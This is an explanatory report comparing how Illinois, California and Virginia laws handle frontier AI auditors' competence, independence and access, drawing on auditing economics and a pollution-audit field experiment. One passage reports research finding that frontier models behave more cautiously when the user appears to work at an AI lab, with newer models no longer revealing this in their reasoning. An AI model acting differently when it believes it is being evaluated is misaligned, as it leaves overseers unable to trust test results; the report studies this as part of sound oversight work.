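# Auditor capacity, independence and access in state-level frontier AI audits

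## What a frontier AI audit is and what it needs

In a frontier AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check whether an AI developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, will require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

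*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, points out that no other state had gone as far as Illinois. California and New York already required developers of this size to publish safety documents, but did not require a yearly audit. California then took a different approach in September 2026, adopting a scheme that Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary. Under this scheme, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning AI auditors that a government body has recognized as competent. CIO Dive reported that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

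These laws depend on a very new field. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing as they defined it did not yet exist, though a growing number of organizations tested models from outside. In September, the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Opponents of the Illinois bill had based their case on this gap. In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to get an audit. After the bill passed, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers.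 Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that nobody yet practices.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes two arguments in response to the shortage of audit expertise. First, developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law itself will create demand for that expertise. Second, the audit is limited in scope. It checks whether a developer follows its own frontier AI framework (the document setting out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks), so it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be.

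The point about modesty seems right to me-too critics of the bill only if the frameworks are concrete.

 

The point about modesty holds only if the frameworks are concrete. The Center itself cites a company's promise that it "may also solicit external expert input", and an auditor could never find that the company had broken that promise. The point about timing is a forecast, since a legal deadline doesn't determine whether eighteen months is long enough to train competent auditors.

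### Four kinds of check on one claim

The Illinois act requires each framework to describe how the developer secures its unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. A developer might write, for example, that only forty named employees can access the weights of its newest model, that a second person must approve each access, and that the company logs every copy.

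Verification means confirming one specific claim. Here an outsider would ask for the access list and count the names, then check that each log entry in a sample has the second approval.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It bears on this claim only from the side. An evaluator might test whether the model, working as an agent inside the company's network, could copy its own weights out. That is worth knowing, but it reveals nothing about the forty employees. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any measurement of a model or of the organization that runs it, so a test break-in at the data center would count for them too.)

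An audit includes both and goes further. The auditor compares the company's records, staff and technology with a standard, and must also ask what the claim leaves out, such as whether the rule of forty covers last year's model or the copy in a customer's data center, and whether the approval step worked all year or only in the week of the visit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. One of their examples is a developer that protects its public product well but its weight storage poorly. The Illinois audit is close to the review that *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes, in which an external party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework.

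An attestation is an outside professional's signed opinion on whether a company's statement about itself is fair. For example, management might state that its controls over the model weights operated as described from January to December, and the professional would test that statement and sign an opinion on it. Because the company drafts the statement, it can choose one that is easy to meet. If it promises only that "appropriate personnel" have access to the weights, it can get a clean opinion even if four hundred people have access. People in AI also use "attestation" loosely for a company's own signed assurance, which is much weaker because no outsider is involved.

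### Assurance and independence

Older auditing professions distinguish two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and reads documents, then reports finding nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough direct evidence to state positively that the claim is fair in all material respects. In the weights example, limited assurance might rest on an interview with the head of security, the written access policy and a few pages of logs that the company picked. Reasonable assurance would call for a sample that the auditor picked, an attempt to get around the approval step, and a comparison of the company's list of copies with what its storage systems hold.

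Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Brundage and colleagues note that the public persistently believes a financial audit rules out fraud, when auditors actually do a narrower job. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for AI audits, and only in the upper two does the auditor set out to catch deliberate deception. The Illinois audit clause specifies no level and refers instead to generally accepted auditing standards. Until someone settles what those standards are for frontier AI, two auditors could both sign off after doing very different amounts of work.

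Independence also has two senses. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects their judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of their ties to the developer would still trust that judgment. A scrupulous auditor who owns shares in the developer may be independent in fact, but outsiders have no good reason to believe it. An auditor who owns no shares but hopes to work there will pass every financial check and may still be lenient. Lawmakers can only write rules about things they can observe, such as shareholdings, fees and past jobs, so their rules mostly govern appearance and affect auditors' judgment indirectly.

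Capture is the drift of an auditor's judgment toward the interests of the company under audit, through money, career hopes or familiarity. Money is the most obvious route, because the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes proposals for private AI verifiers on this ground. Illinois permits the arrangement but forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is necessary but insufficient, since an auditor may still expect next year's contract or continued access to depend on a favorable finding.

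Familiarity can compromise an auditor's independence even when no money is involved. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko he expects that the auditors will get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

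### Access to the model and to the company

Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Most outside evaluators were working this way at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal computations to look for things the outputs may not reveal, such as a capability the model doesn't display during testing.

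Some evidence supports that worry. Krywko describes work from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor with only black-box access therefore has a harder time telling whether a model would behave as well with ordinary users.

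An auditor could not settle the claim about the forty employees by questioning the model, or even with full access to its weights, because neither reliably reveals who can copy the model. To find that out, the auditor needs to examine logs and storage systems and talk to staff. Chiodo prioritizes talking to staff because, in his experience, an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none.

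### How capacity, independence and access conflict

State audits therefore need enough qualified people, some protection against capture, and enough access to support a conclusion. Improving any one of these tends to make another harder to achieve.

Many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Former employees can't always sell their shares at short notice, because many of the companies are private. The shortage looks worse if, as Chiodo argues, an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, since a role with no counterpart among the auditors goes unaudited. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise: lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company, other team members disclose what they own, and recent employees of AI companies work only as subcontractors on narrow technical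 questions. They concede that a lead auditor could then serve as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

Deeper access brings a security problem. To check that only forty people can reach the weights, an auditor may also need access to them, or at least need to learn how the defenses work. The information that would convince an outsider is often the information that would do the most harm if it leaked, a problem arms-control researchers call the transparency-security trade-off. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping auditors on company premises, issuing them monitored devices or dividing sensitive material among several people, and the Illinois act lets them restrict note-taking and copying. But these precautions take time and give the company some control over how the auditor works.

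Access also costs money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a light engagement of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous access with specialized technical checks would cost several million dollars a year. Someone also has to pay for computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. It depended on the company under investigation for the resources to investigate deeply, which makes it appear less independent but is not evidence that its judgment was biased.

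The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard for auditors to stay financially independent of their clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm with clients of equal size needs at least seven to keep each at or below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. A specialist that audits only five frontier developers of equal size gets a fifth of its income from each, so losing one would hurt it financially. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. A firm could also take on clients outside the frontier, though its scarce experts would then have to spend time on other work.

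Training more auditors wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the number of audit firms doubles while the number of large developers stays the same, each firm has fewer clients on average and each developer has more auditors to choose from, including lenient ones. When developers pay their own auditors, adding capacity could therefore make capture more likely, unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor or an oversight body punishes lenient work.

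### Evidence in place of an audit

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois act or the new California laws. The nearest equivalent is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first assessments to reach the lowest of their four grades. Anthropic agreed to that review voluntarily, and no statute set its terms.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. The legal texts specify what auditors must do but leave much open. Economists have studied how the source of an auditor's pay changes what the auditor reports, using theory and field experiments, though the experiments come from other industries. Financial auditing has the longest record of companies paying their own examiners, and SOC 2 reports, which are attestations about a company's data security, provide a more recent example from the technology sector. Earlier laws requiring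 new kinds of audit give some idea of how quickly a profession forms to carry them out. The evidence on AI itself consists of counts of the organizations that now evaluate models, experiments comparing what testers find with different degrees of access, and a few cases in which developers gave outsiders access.

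## What state laws require of auditors

California considered requiring audits of frontier developers before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly third-party audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, lawmakers cut an audit clause from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, before passing the rest. They did so even though the state's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

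As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require independent audits, but accounts differ on when the requirement was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the duties in the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also places the duty in the original act, and adds that a later amendment dropped it. MultiState mentions it only as part of the bill as introduced. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that has no audit clause and no penalty for going without an audit.

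The clause survived in Illinois, where the Senate voted 52–5 for the bill on May 21, 2026, and the House voted 110–0 for it six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) considers the rest of the act very similar in scope and substance to the California and New York laws.

### The Illinois audit clause

Section 10(d) of the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with all of section 10. This audit is somewhat broader than checking whether the company follows its own framework. Section 10 also requires the framework to address ten topics, from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and it may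 not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

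The audit doesn't cover some of the developer's other duties, including the requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (section 15) and the whistleblower protections (section 20). An auditor would still encounter incident handling, because it is one of the ten framework topics, but the act doesn't require the auditor to check that the developer filed its incident reports on time.

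The wording of Illinois's law could weaken its audits. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's amended act, which no longer requires audits, calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. The Illinois wording therefore gives an auditor less basis than New York's would for calling a vague framework deficient.

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028. An auditor who began that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine, only the framework and any reports the company had published with new models. The act doesn't specify when the auditor must finish or what period the audit must cover. Its only deadline is for publication, 30 days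 after the developer receives the report, so the first reports could appear late in 2028 or even in 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This experience requirement applies to the firm, so a large accounting firm could meet it by contracting with a few outside specialists, and the clause doesn't expressly require those specialists to work on the audit. This should let more firms enter the market, but it also permits the arrangement that worried Brundage and colleagues, in which one person signs the audit and a subcontractor does the work.

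The act's independence rules ban fees that depend on the audit's result, forbid a developer to retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and require some disclosure. The act doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, how much of the auditor's income can come from one client, or what other services the auditor can sell to that client. It also doesn't impose a waiting period on people who move between an auditor and a developer.

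For individual auditors, the act relies on disclosure. The report must list everyone involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the firm's procedures for managing those conflicts. If a team member owns shares in the developer, the report would have to disclose that conflict, but the clause doesn't clearly bar that person from working on the audit.

The access rule entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. For security, the developer can restrict notes and copies, require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to keep or remove anything, and bind them to confidentiality. These conditions make sense for documents that describe how a company guards its model weights. But auditors normally keep the evidence behind an opinion so that someone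 else can check their work. If the developer holds all the evidence, a reviewer would have to ask the audited company for it.

### What the Illinois report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must list and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures the company uses to make sure people follow its rules, and of whether the senior staff responsible have the authority they need. This assessment may be the most demanding requirement, since it applies even when the auditor finds no deviation. The report must also explain the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and it ends with the lead auditor's signature.

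Only the auditor and the developer are certain to see all of this. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, and can remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

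State officials can also request access to the report, but the act applies the same redactions to that access, so on a plain reading they gain nothing new by asking. However, Section 15 exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices, along with any auditor's working papers that reach them. The drafters evidently expected officials to hold such documents sometimes. The attorney general might obtain them through a lawsuit against the developer, but the audit clause itself gives officials no way to get them.

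Officials who see only the redacted report can't compare the auditor's conclusions with the full findings, and can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. This makes it harder to oversee both the auditor and the company. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's original act would have let state officials see unredacted safety protocols, though it too would have sent them a summary of the audit report.

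The act doesn't require the auditor to report violations to the state, even serious ones. An auditor could presumably report critical safety incidents to the state, as members of the public can, but the developer's confidentiality terms might prevent this. The whistleblower section protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents and doesn't mention auditors.

### Who pays the penalties

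The Illinois act penalizes only developers. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include making a prohibited false statement and failing to have an independent audit, publish a required document or comply with the developer's own framework. An auditor who does careless work or signs a false report faces no penalty under the act, although ordinary contract and fraud law would still apply.

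A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million. It is also less than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most intensive audits. A company that cared only about the fines might therefore prefer skipping an audit to buying an expensive one, but buying a cheap one would be a much better option. Bad publicity probably gives developers a stronger reason to comply than the fines do.

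The penalties also give a developer, which picks its own auditor, a reason to want a clean report. If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, the company must publish that finding and send it to the attorney general, who can use it as a lead for a penalty case. A clean report may help the company in court, because the ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The act has no safe harbor from penalties for problems that an auditor found and the company then fixed. Such a provision would have made it less risky to hire an honest auditor.

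### California's two laws

Newsom approved California's two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Auditors can choose whether to seek the state designation under SB 813, but they must join the registry under AB 1405 before doing certain kinds of work. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses control it. An IVO can accept payment from those companies "at reasonable market rates", but, as in Illinois, the payment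 can't depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

SB 813 has no access clause, so an IVO will see whatever its contract with the developer lets it see. The law also does not require anyone to give the state an audit report. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must describe its own standards and methods, and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, so California will learn little from these reports about the companies the IVO examines.

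The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill originally had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems, but lawmakers removed the commission in August 2026. Under the law as passed, an audit that follows an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This still gives developers some reason to pay for a voluntary audit, but much less than the original presumption would have.

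From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A check of whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires would probably count, but a test of what a model can do probably would not unless it formed part of such a check. The law exempts any audit that another statute required before the new rules take effect, which might include the Illinois audits.

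Auditors must register under AB 1405 to conduct covered audits, but registration is mostly paperwork. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words and an account of the standards it applies. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, and the state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Designation under SB 813, unlike registration, involves a judgment of expertise, but an auditor can work without it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates what the two California laws do when it describes them as creating a licensing process for IVOs.

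The conduct rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work for the client. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. An individual can't seek or accept a job with the audited company while participating in the audit.

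That last rule replaced a stricter one in an earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor open job talks with the company as soon as the audit work is finished. The earlier draft also barred an audit if the company had employed the auditor during the previous 12 months. The enacted version is narrower. A registered firm can't assign anyone to the audit whom the company employed during the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. The law therefore restricts the company's recent employees more than auditors who hope to work there, although both may have reasons to be lenient.

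Licensed accountants get a partial exemption. They must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow their profession's standards and their report covers the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules and should make it easier for them to enter the market. It also means that the Board, which has long experience with accountants but none with frontier models, will judge whether they audited an AI company properly.

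The finished report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least 10 years. Illinois has neither rule, and its act lets developers forbid auditors to keep any materials.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. Investigations depend on complaints, and few outsiders will see a bad report, so complaints are most likely to come from someone inside the audit firm. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't stop employees from reporting its violations to the state or retaliate against them if they do.

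### Virginia's study and a comparison

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have had a state agency license IVOs with help from an advisory board, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what it would cost and whether good measures of AI risk exist. The commission has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended, but the act does not require one.

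An IVO of the kind Virginia is studying would assess whether AI models or applications follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage. That involves judging the practices themselves, which the Illinois audit largely does not require.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | Optional state designation for auditors | Compulsory registration for covered audits | A feasibility study |
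| Key date | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registry and ban from January 1, 2029 | Report due November 1, 2026 |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", with experience employing or contracting with experts | Agency writes criteria, considering technical expertise | Team must have the necessary skills; no test to register | No rule yet |
| Independence | No financial interest either way; no pay based on results | Market-rate pay allowed; no pay based on results; no control by the client | No ties likely to impair judgment; no job talks during the audit; limits on recent employees of the client | No rule yet |
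| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security conditions | No rule | No right of access, but the report must disclose gaps | No rule yet |
| Who receives the audit report | Developer in full; public and state with redactions | No rule | Audited company | No rule yet |
| Sanctions | On developers: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | On auditors: suspension or loss of designation | On auditors: removal from registry and referral for enforcement | None |

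Illinois requires audits but has no public body that approves auditors, while California will approve auditors but doesn't require frontier audits. Developers can't count on California's designations for the first Illinois audits, because the California agency doesn't even have to publish its criteria until the day the Illinois duty begins.

### What the texts leave undefined

No Illinois agency is responsible for judging whether an auditor is competent. The developer decides that when it hires one. If it chooses badly, the attorney general would have to argue in court that the developer had failed to get the kind of audit the act requires. The state could pay for more supervision, since large developers must cover the cost of administering the act from 2027, but the act doesn't direct anyone to spend that money on checking auditors.

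The Business Software Alliance (2026) made a related complaint in a letter to Senator McNerney five days before the legislature gave SB 813 final approval. The group argued that the bill set "few objective minimum qualifications" for IVOs. An applicant would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable audits, accreditation from a recognized body or independently validated methods. The group warned that, because a state designation lends credibility with customers and courts, California could give the same status to organizations of very different quality.

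The group opposed the bill as a whole and has interests on both sides of the market, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as the accounting firm EY, but its description of the text is accurate. The final law lists what the agency should consider and lets it decide how much is enough. This approach can reasonably be defended. Requiring a record of comparable audits might have excluded every applicant, because nobody has yet done this work under a state law, and accreditation would help only if an accrediting body had a suitable standard to apply. The agency can write stricter criteria and revise them as the field develops, but until it publishes them, a firm planning to apply can't know whether it would qualify.

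The standards for the audits are just as unsettled. Illinois invokes "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American accounting are rules for auditing financial statements, and the act doesn't explain how they would apply to model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities. AB 1405 requires widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that none exist. Under SB 813, standards are identified with the help of working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Business Software Alliance objected that the law doesn't specify who formally identifies a standard or how, even though an audit that follows one can count in court.

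The Illinois ban on a "financial interest" clearly covers an auditor that owns a stake in the developer, but harder cases will soon come up. A large accounting firm may sell consulting services to the developer or buy millions of dollars of AI services from it. The firm's pension fund may hold an index fund that includes the developer's parent company. A broad reading of the phrase could disqualify most large firms, while a narrow one would permit business relationships worth far more than the audit fee. AB 1405 handles this better because it explicitly mentions business relationships, and its test is whether a tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

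Access raises similar questions. In the earlier example, a developer promises to let only forty employees reach its newest model's weights, with a second person approving each access. Access logs are clearly "materials", and an auditor could hardly check the promise without them. It is less clear whether the term covers an interview with the engineer who approves requests, an attempt to get around the approval step, or direct use of the model. The act's access clause doesn't mention staff, systems or models. The act also doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when auditor and developer disagree. An auditor who is refused access can narrow the audit, describe the limited information reviewed, or resign. Unlike AB 1405, the Illinois act doesn't expressly require the report to list what the auditor could not see.

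The auditor has to decide what "substantially complied" and "material" mean. Suppose a developer's framework promises that only forty people will have access to the model weights, but the logs show that forty-three had access for one weekend during an emergency repair. One auditor might call that a material deviation, because the promise was exact and the weights are among the company's most dangerous assets. Another might leave it out, because the three extra people were trusted engineers and nothing went wrong. The act supports either choice. The developer could face a penalty for breaking its framework, so it has reason to look for an auditor who would leave the deviation out.

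## Paying the auditor: theory and field experiments

Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but the ban doesn't cover the fees an auditor hopes to earn in later years. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor next time. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why a company's current auditor has so much to lose from being replaced.

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarizes her argument. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Rival bidders know that later audits will cost the winner less, so they compete by offering a first-year fee below cost, a practice called low-balling. The winner makes up the loss through later fees that exceed its costs. If the client leaves unexpectedly, the auditor loses those later profits,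 which gives the client bargaining power.

A rival can't easily undercut the current auditor later on, because changing auditors has drawbacks for the company too. The British government paper *Switching costs* lists several, including that a new auditor is more likely to make mistakes before it knows the company and may take a less favorable view of an accounting treatment that its predecessor accepted. A new auditor of a frontier developer would also have to learn where the company keeps its model weights, how its logs work and who approves what. These drawbacks probably discourage a developer from dismissing an auditor over a small disagreement. They protect the auditor less when a finding could lead to a penalty case and bad headlines.

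### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has seriously breached its own safety framework. The auditor can report the breach and lose the client, or it can sign a clean report, which would be a false pass. Let V be the present value of the profits it expects from keeping the client, p the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L the loss the auditor would then suffer. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

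p × L > V.

The following figures are illustrative. A developer pays its auditor $5 million a year, and the auditor keeps 20% of that, or $1 million, as profit. The auditor expects to keep the client for ten more years. At a discount rate of 10%, the profits are worth

V = $1 million × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ $6.1 million.

If a false pass has a 5% chance of discovery, the auditor's loss on discovery must exceed about $123 million, or 123 times its yearly profit from the client, to deter it.

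The example assumes that an honest report always loses the client and that discovery is immediate. If an honest report lost the client only half the time, the required loss would fall to about $61 million. If discovery took five years, discounting would raise the original $123 million to about $198 million. The loss would have to come from lawsuits, a damaged reputation or departing clients, since the Illinois act doesn't penalize auditors.

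DeAngelo thought the threat of losing clients could be enough to keep an auditor honest. She described the profits an auditor earns from its other clients as a "collateral bond", which it forfeits if those clients learn that it cheated. A large audit firm has more to forfeit than a small one, so it should be more independent. In the example, the auditor would need more than twenty clients of equal value, all of which would leave if they discovered the cheating. A specialist with five such clients could lose only about $31 million, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20% to keep it honest.

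By this reasoning, developers should hire large accounting firms, which have many other clients, provided those clients care how the firm audits AI companies. A bank might keep its auditor even if a separate team at the same firm had mishandled an audit of an AI company.

Simunic and Stein also pointed out that the whole argument depends on auditing having a significant learning curve, which nobody had shown empirically as of 1986. And they found it unclear why a larger bond would make an auditor more likely to discover a problem.

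Some evidence from financial auditing also suggests that important clients don't always get gentler treatment. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that, among potentially distressed companies, auditors were more likely to give their larger clients a "going concern" report, a warning that the company might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers room to manipulate earnings. The paper attributes this caution to auditors' wish to protect their reputations.

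A frontier developer would also be a conspicuous client, and a scandal there could badly damage its auditor. However, a weak control over model weights might go unnoticed for years, or until a thief exploited it, whereas everyone can see that something went wrong when a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean report. This means p could be much lower for an AI audit than for a financial one.

Now suppose that a regulator randomly assigns auditors to developers each year and the developers can't refuse. An auditor may still earn $1 million a year, but its next assignment no longer depends on whether the last client liked its report. The part of V that comes from audit fees falls to zero, and without other inducements even a small expected loss would deter a false pass. The client could still offer a bribe, a consulting contract or a job.

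Random assignment also doesn't give the auditor a reason to work hard. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has less reason to hide breaches, but it could save money by not looking for them, so someone also has to check its work.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform that combined random assignment with such checks, in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant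 and the regulator.

The scheme already had stricter rules for auditors than Illinois has now. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant representatives all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

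Audit prices were further evidence that some auditors were selling reports without taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, while the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800.

The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the reformed group they made four changes:

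- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent technical colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen but not when. The median back-check came ten days after the audit visit.
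- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

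Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

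The reform reduced that overstatement by about 80%, to roughly 5 percentage points, but it didn't end false reporting. For particulate matter, auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

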